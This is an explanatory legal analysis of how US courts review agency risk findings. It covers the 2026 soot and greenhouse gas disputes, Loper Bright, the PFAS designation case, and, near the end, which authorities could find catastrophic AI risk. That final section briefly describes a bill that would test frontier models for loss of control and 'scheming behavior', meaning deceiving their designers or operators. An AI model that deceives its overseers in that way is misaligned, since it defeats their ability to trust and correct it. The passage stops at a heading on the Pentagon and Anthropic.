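The leading case on changes of policy is *FCC v. Fox* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even a single expletive on television as indecent. The Supreme Court held that an agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for the new position. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain the change in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

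The D.C. Circuit reviewed such a reversal in *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on June 26, 2026. The case concerned the national limit on fine particles, or soot. The Clean Air Act requires a limit that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety", but fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero. Scientists therefore cannot identify a safe level, and the EPA Administrator has to decide how much risk to allow.

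The main evidence comes from studies that link people's health to the particles in their air. Each study reports the average concentration its subjects breathed, and EPA is most confident of the link to ill health at concentrations near that average.

In 2020 Andrew Wheeler, President Trump's EPA Administrator, kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Some members of the agency's committee of outside scientific advisers thought the evidence of serious harm was still too uncertain to justify a lower limit. Others pointed to studies that found harm even after researchers excluded exposures above 12. Wheeler was wary of relying on individual studies, so he averaged the average pollution concentrations from multiple studies. The result, 13.5, was above the existing limit, which he took as support for keeping it.

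Michael Regan, President Biden's Administrator, cut the limit to 9 in 2024. He set it slightly below the lowest average in the key American studies, which was 9.3.

In a hypothetical case, three studies find harm at average concentrations of 9, 13 and 18. Wheeler's method uses the average of the three, 13.3, so a limit of 12 looks protective. Regan's method would set the limit just below 9. Wheeler's method guards against one unreliable study. But a finding of harm at 18 is no reason to doubt a finding of harm at 9, so Regan's method better fits a law that requires a margin of safety, provided the lowest study is sound.

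Regan also had evidence that Wheeler did not. The study with the 9.3 average was new, and several other new studies did more to rule out other causes of illness. The advisers now all agreed that 12 was too high, though most were new to the committee. Only two had served in both reviews, and one of those had changed sides. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and the rest preferred 10 to 11.

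Industry groups argued that EPA's own analysis supported a limit of 10 rather than 9. EPA had said that a limit 15 to 18 percent above a study's average would generally keep people's exposure below that average. For a study average of 9.3, that gives a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. Regan answered that he also wanted to protect people who live where the air is dirtiest. The court accepted this and found that he had adequately explained departing from Wheeler's decision. It added that 9 was not the only limit the evidence could support.

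Lee Zeldin became Administrator in 2025, after the court heard argument. EPA first asked the judges to wait while it reviewed the rule, and twice told them it intended to write a replacement. In November 2025 it asked them to cancel the rule instead, and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant".

EPA gave two reasons, and neither involved disputing the health evidence. It argued that the Act let it revise a limit between five-yearly reviews only after a "thorough review", and that Regan had not done one. It also argued that he should have considered costs.

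The judges decided these questions of law for themselves and rejected both arguments. The word "thorough" appears in the Act's sentence on five-year reviews but not in the next sentence, which allows earlier revisions. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits.

The court deferred to Regan's scientific judgment in the 2024 rule. Zeldin had no competing scientific judgment to present, only a motion. If the judges had granted it, the limit of 12 would have returned without a proposal, public comments or any new explanation of the studies. An Administrator can still try to restore that limit, but must go through those steps.

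The ruling does not establish that Wheeler's decision was lawful. Opponents challenged that decision too, but the court has kept their case on hold for more than five years.

### The 2026 repeal of the greenhouse gas finding

In February 2026 Zeldin withdrew the 2009 finding and repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. This time EPA went through a rulemaking, which drew about 572,000 comments. The agency proposed several grounds for the repeal but adopted only some of them.

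| Ground | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Air pollution" means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure | Legal | Adopted |
| EPA cannot make the finding separately from the standards, or assess danger separately from vehicles' contribution to it | Legal | Adopted |
| Congress did not clearly give EPA such an important decision | Legal | Adopted |
| Vehicle standards are futile because they barely affect the climate | Legal, based on climate modeling | Adopted |
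| The science no longer supports the 2009 finding | Scientific | Dropped |
| No available technology would make a measurable difference | Technical and legal | Dropped |
| Higher car prices keep older, dirtier cars on the road | Economic | Dropped |

The scientific ground drew more comments than any other. In its July 2025 proposal, EPA argued that the 2009 projections were too pessimistic. The challengers say the agency relied on a draft report by the Climate Working Group, a panel set up by the Department of Energy. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, submitted a new report during the comment period. Commenters who cited it said the evidence of danger had become stronger since 2009.

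In the final rule, EPA said it was not relying on the Working Group's report "for any aspect of this final action", partly because of concerns that commenters had raised. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a court filing in which the challengers say that the group was a "cherry-picked" set of climate skeptics, that a federal court found it had violated transparency laws, and that it has since been disbanded. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls the group's five members some of the top people in the field.

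EPA said that Zeldin still had concerns about the 2009 science, but that the agency had no authority under section 202 to resolve them. In the repeal, EPA therefore neither endorsed that science nor found that greenhouse gases are safe.

EPA's main legal argument is that *Massachusetts* decided only what an "air pollutant" is, not what counts as "air pollution" that endangers people. From 1965 to 2009, EPA used this part of section 202 in at least 15 rules, all about local or regional pollution. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that a gas can be an air pollutant under the Act's general definition without being one in every program. EPA also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

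These arguments have some force, but *Massachusetts* is a serious obstacle. It concerned the same section, 202, and the Court sent the case back so that EPA could judge whether greenhouse gases from cars endanger the public. That would have been pointless if the section did not cover climate change. The Act also defines effects on "welfare" to include effects on weather and climate. EPA's best reply is that the Court expressly left open whether EPA had to make a finding, and decided the case before its recent rulings on major questions.

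### The futility analysis

The futility argument is the only surviving ground that depends on scientific evidence. EPA estimated that if every car and truck in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, by 2100 the world would be 0.037°C cooler and the sea 1.4 centimeters lower than otherwise. Actual standards apply only to new vehicles and do not eliminate their emissions, so EPA halved these effects for illustration, to about 0.019°C and 0.7 centimeters. It called these effects trivial compared with the cost, which it estimated in the trillions of dollars.

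EPA assumed the climate models were valid when it reached these figures. In this argument, it accepts that emissions warm the planet and claims only that American vehicles account for too little of the warming.

EPA compared the 0.037°C with the variation in measured global temperature from 2016 to 2025, which was 0.14°C, almost four times as large. This comparison is not very useful because it shows whether anyone could detect the effect in the temperature record, but not whether the effect is harmful. The cancers that the Consumer Product Safety Commission feared from foam insulation would also have been undetectable in national statistics.

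EPA has a stronger point about what regulation can achieve. Limits on soot or smog from American cars improve Americans' health whatever other countries do, but the climate depends mostly on emissions elsewhere. EPA argues that Congress does not normally expect agencies to impose huge costs for almost no benefit, and that even a precautionary statute requires a rule to do some good.

The objection is that the same reasoning would exempt nearly every source of a problem with many causes. Judge Wright made this point in *Ethyl* about lead from food and lead from air, and EPA made it in 2009 when it said that all contributors had to do their part. EPA answers that such problems are for Congress to deal with. That may be right as policy, but Congress wrote "contribute to" in section 202 and set no minimum share.

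### The challenge in court

States, cities, and environmental and health groups have challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1037). They defend the 2009 reading of the Act and also object that EPA never let the public comment on the modeling behind the futility argument. They say in their filing that EPA replaced its original analysis with one built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs".

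If that is accurate, it is a real defect. EPA replies that commenters ran their own models and got similar results. That could matter, because the challengers may have to show that a chance to comment would probably have changed the rule. The refiners in *Small Refiner* failed to show this about studies EPA added two days before its final rule. Even if the challengers won on this point, that would not bring back the finding, since EPA maintains that each of its legal grounds is enough without the modeling.

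In June 2026, many of the challengers also notified EPA that they would file a separate lawsuit against it for ignoring their petitions to fix the procedural problems (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). EPA had 180 days to respond, until about December 9.

The main case has moved slowly. On April 22 the court set deadlines of May 20 for procedural motions and June 4 for motions that could dispose of the case. It declined to ask for a briefing timetable before ruling on those motions, according to Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. One motion asked the court to suspend the repeal. On July 29 most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA could redo its futility analysis. In mid-August, motions were still undecided and there was no schedule for merits briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*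 (2026), a Watts Up With That? blog post that accuses the challengers of stalling.

Menton asks whether the court itself intends to stall until a new administration can reverse the repeal in 2029, but concedes that it is too early to know. Menton also suspects that the motions filed in May were meant to delay the case by a few months. Delay could help the challengers, but they also have a legitimate interest in testing an analysis they had not seen before.

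### Why an agency may prefer to argue about the law

*EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, describes the administration's strategy as arguing about statutory authority rather than climate science. This choice seems strange at first, because courts give agencies great deference on science but, since *Loper Bright*, decide for themselves what a statute means.

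But deference helps only an agency that can explain its scientific judgment. Under *Fox*, EPA would have had to give a detailed justification for rejecting its own 2009 findings. It would also have had to answer the National Academies and the many commenters who defended those findings. Once it dropped the scientific ground, it said it no longer needed to respond to those comments.

The precautionary wording made a scientific justification even harder. The test is whether danger "may reasonably be anticipated", and an uncertain danger can meet it, so pointing to gaps in the evidence is not enough. Some commenters made this objection, and EPA answered that it was not relying on a new scientific finding.

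Reversing a policy on legal grounds also makes it easier for an agency to dismiss the interests of people who relied on it. Commenters said that companies had invested $211 billion in electric vehicles and related manufacturing. An agency that changes its policy by choice has to weigh such interests and might phase in the change. EPA said it had no authority to keep the standards even temporarily, so the investments could not justify keeping them.

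Courts are also less strict about an agency's reasons on questions of law. In the soot case, the D.C. Circuit noted that the rule confining an agency to its original reasons does not apply to the interpretation of a statute. A gap in EPA's explanation could therefore hurt a scientific argument more than a legal one.

None of this proves that EPA's legal argument is insincere. If section 202 does not cover climate change, EPA should not settle the science under it, and it makes sense to decide the legal question first. But EPA had offered the scientific ground as a fallback in case its legal reading failed, and it dropped that fallback after seeing the comments.

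The choice greatly affects what later administrations can do. A scientific judgment lasts until another Administrator makes a different one and can defend it, as Regan did with soot. If the Supreme Court adopted EPA's reading of section 202, no Administrator could restore the finding, however strong the evidence became, unless Congress changed the law. If the courts reject that reading, EPA could still try to repeal the finding, but it would have to make the scientific case it avoided in 2026.

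## What Loper Bright changed and what it left alone

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the deference that agencies used to get on questions of law. It did not change the deference they get on facts and policy, so it matters most when a risk finding depends on the meaning of a word such as "danger". EPA chose to repeal its greenhouse gas finding on legal grounds, which judges now assess without deferring to the agency.

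### Chevron's two steps

The older rule came from *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution permits. The Clean Air Act required a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of pollution. EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source. A company could then install a dirtier machine without a permit if it offset the extra emissions elsewhere in the plant. If each machine had counted as a source, the company would have needed the permit.

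The Supreme Court upheld EPA's reading under a two-step test. A court first had to use the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly settled the question. If Congress had, the agency's view made no difference. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible agency reading, even if the judges would have read the law differently. The Court found that Congress had not settled what a "source" was, and it accepted EPA's reading even though the agency had changed its interpretation from time to time.

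*Chevron* was useful to every administration because an agency could win in court with one reasonable reading of a statute under one President and with the opposite reading under the next.

### From a permissible reading to the best one

*Loper Bright* began when the National Marine Fisheries Service made some herring boat owners pay for government observers on their boats. The fisheries statute expressly allowed this in certain other fisheries but did not mention it for Atlantic herring. Two appeals courts relied on *Chevron* to uphold the charge. The Supreme Court took the cases only to decide whether to keep *Chevron*, so it never ruled on who should pay.

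Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, started from section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" and sets deferential standards for reviewing an agency's factual findings and policy choices but none for its legal interpretations. *Chevron* had presumed that when Congress left a statute ambiguous, it wanted the agency to choose the meaning. Roberts called this a fiction, since legislators often leave ambiguities by accident or because they never considered the question. In cases that involve no agency, judges resolve ambiguities by working out the statute's best meaning. Roberts saw no reason for them to do otherwise when an agency has offered its own interpretation, and wrote that a reading other than the best one is "not permissible".

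An agency can still try to persuade the court. Roberts kept the approach of *Skidmore*, a 1944 case, which gives an agency's view weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. A reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. If a statute covers "persistent" chemicals, for example, an agency's knowledge of how long different chemicals last could help a judge decide what Congress meant by the word.

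Suppose Congress lets an agency ban any toy that endangers children:

| Dispute | Under *Chevron* | Since *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|---|
| Does "children" include 15-year-olds? | The court accepts a reasonable answer from the agency | The court decides |
| The same, but the law says "children, as the agency defines them" | The court accepts a reasonable definition | The same, within limits that the court sets |
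| How many children choke on the toy? | The court defers | The same |
| Should the agency ban the toy or require a warning? | The court defers | The same |

### Words that hand the choice to an agency

The second row of the table is an example of delegation. Roberts accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion. Some statutes tell an agency to define a term, others let it fill in the details of a scheme, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

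Several of the examples in his footnotes come from risk regulation. One law requires companies to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about any defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard", and leaves the Commission to define that phrase. Another requires limits on water pollution whenever discharges would, "in the judgment of" EPA's Administrator, interfere with certain water quality standards.

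The second example is a good sign for EPA's power over air pollution. Since 1977 the test under the Clean Air Act has been whether, in the Administrator's judgment, pollution may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health. A court could well conclude that Congress let the Administrator decide how much danger is enough. But judges would still decide what kinds of danger count, which is the main legal dispute over the greenhouse gas repeal.

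A court can still reject an agency's choice under a flexibly worded statute. Roberts took part of his account of delegation from *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case about a law that required EPA to regulate power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA lost because it had refused to consider cost when it made that finding.

### What happens to older rulings

The Supreme Court said that the decades of holdings that used *Chevron* to uphold agency actions still stand, and that reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a good enough reason to overrule them. For instance, Judge Bork's 1987 ruling on vinyl chloride let EPA consider cost when it added a margin of safety, partly because he deferred to the agency. To get that ruling overturned, an opponent would now need a stronger argument than that *Chevron* has been overruled.

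This protection covers only what a court has already decided. Many agencies have relied for years on readings of their statutes that nobody challenged, and courts no longer defer to those readings when someone challenges them. *Corner Post* leaves some of them open to challenge long after the agency adopted them.

### Justice Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, dissenting for the Court's three liberals, argued that some statutory questions have no answer that judges can find in the text. The Food and Drug Administration regulates proteins as biological products, so someone has to decide when a chain of amino acids is long or orderly enough to be a protein. Congress told two agencies to restore "the natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, so someone must also decide how many aircraft may fly over it. Kagan thought Congress would want agencies to make these decisions because they have expertise and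 experience and answer to an elected President.

Kagan also denied that section 706 settled the matter. The section does not specify a standard of review for questions of law, though it expressly provides for courts to try certain facts afresh. In her view, a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a legal question. Roberts replied that courts had always decided such questions independently, so Congress did not need to say so. The text fits either view, and the history is more mixed than Roberts suggested, since the Court sometimes deferred to agencies in the years just before the APA.

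Among the questions that Kagan expected courts to control from then on was "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

Kagan's Grand Canyon example is the most relevant to risk findings. "Significant risk" is much like "natural quiet", because a judge cannot learn from a dictionary whether one death in 5,000 is significant. The majority could answer that words like these do delegate the choice to the agency. If judges accept that answer readily, *Loper Bright* will change less for words of degree than for words such as "source". But Kagan warned that judges would now have to look for delegations one statute at a time and would disagree about the results. Justice Scalia had once supported *Chevron* because it made that search unnecessary.

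### "May present substantial danger"

The D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on August 18, 2026, is the fullest test so far of a precautionary statute under the new rule. It concerned PFOA and PFOS, two of the "forever chemicals" that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in products such as nonstick pans, rainwear and firefighting foam.

The 1980 Superfund law lets EPA designate a substance as hazardous if its release "may present substantial danger". EPA designated the two chemicals in 2024, adding them to a list of more than 800. Companies must now report any release of more than a pound, and the government can make polluters pay for cleanups that public funds would otherwise have covered. Seven industry groups asked the court to vacate the designation, and the Trump administration defended it.

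The groups argued that "may" requires EPA to find that a release *will* create a substantial danger. Judge Millett, writing for all three judges, owed EPA's reading no deference but agreed with it. Dictionaries from around 1980 showed that the ordinary meaning of "may" was possibility. The statute also refers to danger "when" a substance is released, which requires EPA to forecast. She would have had to replace "may" with "will" to accept the groups' reading.

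She then turned to *Ethyl*, where Judge Wright had observed in 1976 that scientists speak of probability more than certainty. Congress presumably knew this when it wrote a law about scientific evidence. If EPA had to be certain what every release would do, she wrote, Congress would have paralyzed its own law.

The groups objected that EPA's reading would allow the agency to designate table salt. Millett answered that the danger must also be "substantial", a word with "real bite". She wrote that the risk of harm must be "both serious and real, not hypothesized". This standard is close to Wright's rule against "hunches or wild guesses", though Millett drew hers from dictionary definitions of "substantial" and "danger".

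EPA had previously treated the two chemicals as "pollutants or contaminants", a category that gives it less power. The groups' other textual argument was that the law's structure required a stronger finding of danger for the category that gives EPA more power. Millett found no such requirement in the text. The two categories differ in whether the danger must be imminent and whether EPA decides site by site or once for the whole country.

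The result favors agencies, but it would probably have been the same under *Chevron*. The groups asked the court to read "may" as "will", and a court could have rejected that reading at *Chevron*'s first step.

### What the groups did not dispute

The groups never denied that PFOA and PFOS could meet the test if EPA had read it correctly. EPA had cited dozens of studies linking the chemicals to low birth weight, weaker immune systems and other harms, and had classed both as likely to cause cancer in people. The D.C. Circuit therefore saw no need to define the limits of "substantial danger".

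That leaves the hardest cases undecided. The opinion does not settle how probable a danger must be, whether a very grave harm can make up for a very low probability, or when a danger is merely "hypothesized". In one place Millett required a real risk, and in another she summed up the test as "a scientifically possible substantial risk of harm". Dozens of studies satisfied both versions in this case, but an agency with a plausible theory and little data would rely on the second, and its opponents on the first.

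### Uncertainty about the cost

EPA was much less sure what the designation would cost, because it did not know where all the contamination was or how many sites would need work. Outside the national list of priority cleanups, it identified 133 sites where contamination was most likely and assumed it would pursue about half of them, 67, over four years. The industry groups cited an estimate of 57,412 contaminated sites. EPA answered that this figure included sites contaminated with any of more than 9,000 related chemicals, not just these two.

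The court accepted EPA's estimates and excused the remaining uncertainty, because designation is only a first step. Before a long-term cleanup, EPA normally has to put the site on the national list, compare the costs of different remedies, and take public comments on both the listing and the choice of remedy. Only about 3 percent of the 53,400 sites assessed since 1980 had reached the list. EPA could not know the costs because they depended on decisions it had not yet made.

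EPA did more than recite "substantial uncertainty", an approach the Supreme Court had rejected in *State Farm*. It explained where the uncertainty came from and how later steps would deal with it. An agency that bans a product outright could not use the same explanation, because the main costs would follow from the ban itself. The court assumed, as EPA had, that the agency had to consider cost when it designated a substance, but left that question open.

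The court reviewed EPA's procedure as it would have before *Loper Bright*. EPA first published its full cost analysis with the final rule, and the groups complained that they had no chance to comment on it. The court rejected that complaint because the analysis built on an earlier one that EPA had put out for comment, and because the groups had themselves asked for more numbers. It distinguished a 2007 case that regulators lost after raising truck drivers' daily driving limit from ten hours to eleven. Their decision had depended on an entirely new curve relating crashes to hours at the wheel, which the public saw only when the rule was final, whereas EPA had added figures that supported its earlier reasoning. The challengers to the greenhouse gas repeal will want to show that EPA's decision similarly depended on new modeling that it released too late for comment.

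### Whether *Ethyl* depended on deference

The D.C. Circuit gave EPA some deference in *Ethyl*, eight years before *Chevron*. In the summary at the head of the opinion, the court gave EPA's reading of "will endanger" "great deference". In the opinion itself, Judge Wright called the reading "the correct one" and argued for it from the text and precedent.

His conclusion that EPA need not prove actual harm does not depend on deference, because he reached it by the methods that *Loper Bright* requires. Judge Millett's opinion makes much the same argument about "may".

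Wright's sliding scale of probability and severity is less secure. He adopted it even though his dictionary referred to "probable" harm, and a judge today looking for the ordinary meaning of "endanger" might not accept that. Other definitions would help EPA, however. One dictionary Millett cited describes danger as exposure to "the chance of evil", without requiring that the evil be probable. She did not need the sliding scale and did not discuss it.

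Wright's third conclusion, that EPA may assess risks and not merely find facts, seems to hold up better after *Loper Bright* than one might expect. In today's terms, he interpreted the statute independently and found that it delegated that authority to EPA. The 1977 amendments have since made the delegation clearer.

*Ethyl* also still binds later D.C. Circuit panels when they interpret the same words. Other appeals courts and the Supreme Court are free to disagree with it.

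### When a legal word meets agreed facts

Suppose a law covers any solvent that presents a "substantial danger", and everyone agrees that a particular solvent will cause one extra cancer for every 10,000 people exposed to it. The agency says that danger is substantial. A manufacturer could argue that "substantial" means a risk of at least one in 1,000. The court would decide that question independently, because it concerns the meaning of the word. Or the manufacturer could accept the agency's definition and argue that a risk of one in 10,000 does not meet it. Lawyers call this a mixed question, because answering it means applying a legal standard to facts.

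*Loper Bright* leaves unclear how courts should review mixed questions of law and fact. Roberts described the Supreme Court's occasional deference on such questions in the 1940s as limited and inconsistent, but he did not say whether courts may still defer in this way. In one of those cases, the Court accepted an agency's decision that a railroad burning coal from mines it had arrangements with was not a coal "producer". Kagan would have gladly kept deference for mixed questions but doubted that the majority meant to. She argued that the distinction between mixed and purely legal questions fails anyway, because an agency that decides whether newsboys are "employees" is also deciding what "employee" means.

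The Supreme Court returned to the subject on March 4, 2026, in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*. A man from El Salvador had sought asylum because a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The immigration judge believed his account but ruled that it did not amount to "persecution". On appeal nobody disputed the facts, so the only question was whether they met the legal standard.

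Justice Jackson, for a unanimous Court, held that judges must defer to the agency's answer unless the evidence would compel any reasonable person to conclude otherwise. Her reasons were specific to immigration law. The statute uses nearly those words to make the agency's "findings of fact" conclusive. In 1992 the Court had applied a similar provision to the whole question of persecution, and Congress then wrote that approach into the law.

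The family did not challenge the agency's requirement that death threats be "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm", so the case did not test the agency's definition of persecution. Jackson noted in a footnote that the government agreed that courts should decide such purely legal questions independently. In two earlier immigration cases, the Court had called similar mixed questions "questions of law", but only to decide whether courts could hear them. Jackson explained that this label does not determine how closely a court should review the agency's answer.

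The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) says that the Court dismissed the argument based on *Loper Bright* in a footnote. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question*, the broader issue of how courts should review mixed questions will have to wait for another case.

An agency that makes risk findings can use *Urias-Orellana* most easily if its own statute makes those findings conclusive when substantial evidence supports them. Other agencies can argue instead that Congress delegated the judgment to them. In the benzene case, Justice Stevens agreed that calling a given level of risk "significant" is largely a policy choice, and *Loper Bright* leaves policy choices to agencies. Either argument should usually get the agency some deference on the solvent manufacturer's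 second claim.

This could discourage agencies from being clear. If an agency announces that every lifetime risk above one in 10,000 is "substantial", opponents can challenge that definition, and a court may review it without deference. If the agency instead explains why a particular solvent is dangerous enough, it can argue more plausibly that it is applying the law to facts. But a published threshold is more useful to the public and makes it easier to see whether the agency treats similar products alike. The safest course is probably to present the threshold as a policy adopted within the agency's delegated power, and to defend it with reasons and evidence.

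### Results so far

By the time the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, federal courts had cited it in more than 18,000 decisions. The Court had used it to uphold agencies' interpretations of statutes at least 70 times, but not since 2016.

The end of *Chevron* deference has not yet produced a run of defeats for EPA in appeals over its risk rules. Courts upheld its estimate for ethylene oxide in *Huntsman* in August 2024, its soot limit in *Kentucky v. EPA* in June 2026, and its designation of two forever chemicals in August 2026. In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated its rule on methylene chloride. Four cases are too few to establish a success rate, especially since *Huntsman* was mainly about facts and EPA had given up part of its defense in the methylene chloride case.

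The end of *Chevron* may affect how much judges' politics matter. Kagan cited a 2018 study by Barnett, Boyd and Walker, which found that *Chevron* had a powerful restraining effect on partisanship. Judges who disagreed about policy could still agree that an agency's reading was reasonable. Roberts answered that a test designed to favor agencies will produce agreement that they should win. That explains the study's finding but doesn't remove the concern, because judges now have to agree on the single best reading. They did agree in the forever chemicals case, where two of the three judges who upheld the Biden-era designation were Trump appointees, but they were interpreting the word "may", which was easier to agree on than "substantial" would have been.

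### Major questions

An agency with persuasive evidence and a plausible reading of the statute can still lose under the major questions doctrine if its rule is important enough and Congress did not clearly authorize it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that Congress had not clearly given EPA the power to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources.

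In *Loper Bright*, Roberts described the major questions doctrine as one of the exceptions the Court had made to *Chevron*. *Chevron* is now gone, but the doctrine's demand for clear authority from Congress remains. That demand is stricter than the search for the best reading, because a judge might think a broad phrase more likely than not covers a new danger and still find that Congress was not clear enough.

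Strong evidence does not solve this problem. In January 2022 the Court blocked an OSHA rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested regularly. The majority thought OSHA's power covered workplace hazards, and that Covid-19 was a risk people also faced at home, in schools and elsewhere. The majority did not deny that the virus was dangerous. Kagan listed this case and *West Virginia* among those in which she thought the Court had substituted its own judgment for an agency's.

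Justice Stevens had a similar concern about OSHA's power in the benzene case, but he used it only to require the agency to find a significant risk. Since *West Virginia*, a court with the same concern can hold that the agency has no power to act.

The doctrine is hard to apply because nobody has settled how important a question must be to trigger it. Kagan conceded in her dissent that judges disagree about the doctrine's nature and scope, but thought it affected only a tiny share of agency interpretations. A rule that adds two chemicals to a list of 800 probably falls outside it, and the *Chamber of Commerce* opinion does not discuss the doctrine. An agency that used an old, general statute to control a new technology across the economy would be much more exposed to a challenge under it.

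### Nondelegation

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand its constitutional power to legislate to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that Congress must make clear both the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. If a court finds neither, it strikes down the statute, and the agency cannot save it by giving better reasons.

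The industry groups in the forever chemicals case argued that "may" should be read as "will", because a power to act on any possible danger would have no limits. The D.C. Circuit found that the statute easily met both parts of the test. Its general policy was to protect people and the environment and make polluters pay, and its requirement of "substantial danger" set a boundary that a court could enforce.

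The Supreme Court has accepted looser wording than that. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it upheld the law that tells EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1991 it upheld a power to restrict a drug temporarily when doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". In *Consumers' Research* it upheld a program that charges telephone companies enough to provide "sufficient" support for universal service. A statute that tells an agency to act on evidence of danger to health should therefore survive, even if the danger is uncertain.

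Justice Rehnquist would have limited delegation more strictly in the benzene case, where he thought Congress had avoided the central choice by telling OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible". No other justice joined his opinion, and later cases rejected his stricter approach. The major questions doctrine is now a greater threat to risk regulators than the nondelegation doctrine, because a court can use it to reject a broad reading of a statute without striking the statute down.

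## Who can make findings of catastrophic AI risk, and which courts review them

No US official has a general power to declare an AI system too dangerous to release. Congress had passed no law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models by mid-September 2026, and appears to have passed none since, though there were dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Several authorities have narrower powers, and the European Commission has the broadest of these.

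| Authority | What it can decide | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's AI center | How a model performs in tests | Usually nobody, because the results bind no one |
| Commerce Department, export controls | Whether a model or chip needs a license to leave the country | Courts, on very limited grounds |
| Commerce Department, foreign technology rules | Whether technology from a foreign adversary poses an undue risk | Federal courts, under the APA |
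| Pentagon | Whether a supplier threatens the security of its systems | A federal trial court or the D.C. Circuit, depending on the statute |
| California's attorney general | Whether to sue a developer for breaking disclosure rules | State courts, which find the facts themselves |
| European Commission | Whether a model poses "systemic risk", and whether to restrict it | The EU's General Court, then its Court of Justice |

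### Existing federal powers

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. It can publish a report finding that a model helps with cyberattacks, but no statute lets it license models or block their release. Such a report has no legal consequences, so a developer that challenged it in court would face the same obstacle as the tobacco companies that sued over EPA's assessment of secondhand smoke.

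Commerce has more power over foreign technology. A 2019 executive order lets it block deals involving companies controlled by foreign adversaries if, among other grounds, the deals pose "an undue risk of catastrophic effects" on critical infrastructure or the digital economy. That is probably the closest current federal rules come to a finding of catastrophic AI risk. In 2024, Commerce used the order to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. But the order would not cover an identical product from an independent American company.

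### Why export controls largely escape review

In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule that required a license to export the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In May 2025 Commerce said it would rescind the rule.

A company that thought the rule had no scientific basis would have had great difficulty making that case in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the APA's rulemaking procedures and from its chapter on judicial review. Commerce therefore need not seek public comment, and section 706 does not apply, so a court cannot set a control aside as arbitrary under *State Farm*. Congress has long treated export controls as matters of foreign policy and national security, where the government may need to act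 quickly or rely on secret information.

Companies can still claim that a control violates the Constitution or that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers. The second claim rarely succeeds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled against a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. The court required the company to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute, which is much harder than showing that the company had the better reading of an ambiguous one.

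Export controls are therefore the easiest option for an official with weak evidence. But they are a poor way to prevent a domestic disaster, because they restrict transfers abroad and to foreign nationals while leaving an American company free to sell its model to other Americans.

### What the pending bills would let officials find

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

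The tests would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate a system. Each developer would get a formal report, but the ban on deployment depends only on whether the developer cooperated, so a model that failed every test could still be deployed. The Energy Secretary could recommend licensing or nationalization, but Congress would have to enact it.

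The bill has no clause on judicial review, so the APA's general rules would apply. A developer could probably challenge an order to hand over its weights, but a bad test report might have no legal effect to challenge. The bill's definitions would matter more if Congress later attached a ban to them. The definition of "loss of control" covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so it would include many ordinary software errors.

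The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Senate negotiators have gone further in a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An official could hardly block a model without making a risk finding. Whether a court upheld that finding would depend heavily on whether the statute required that the model be "likely" to cause a disaster or only that it "may" do so.

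### The Pentagon and Anthropic

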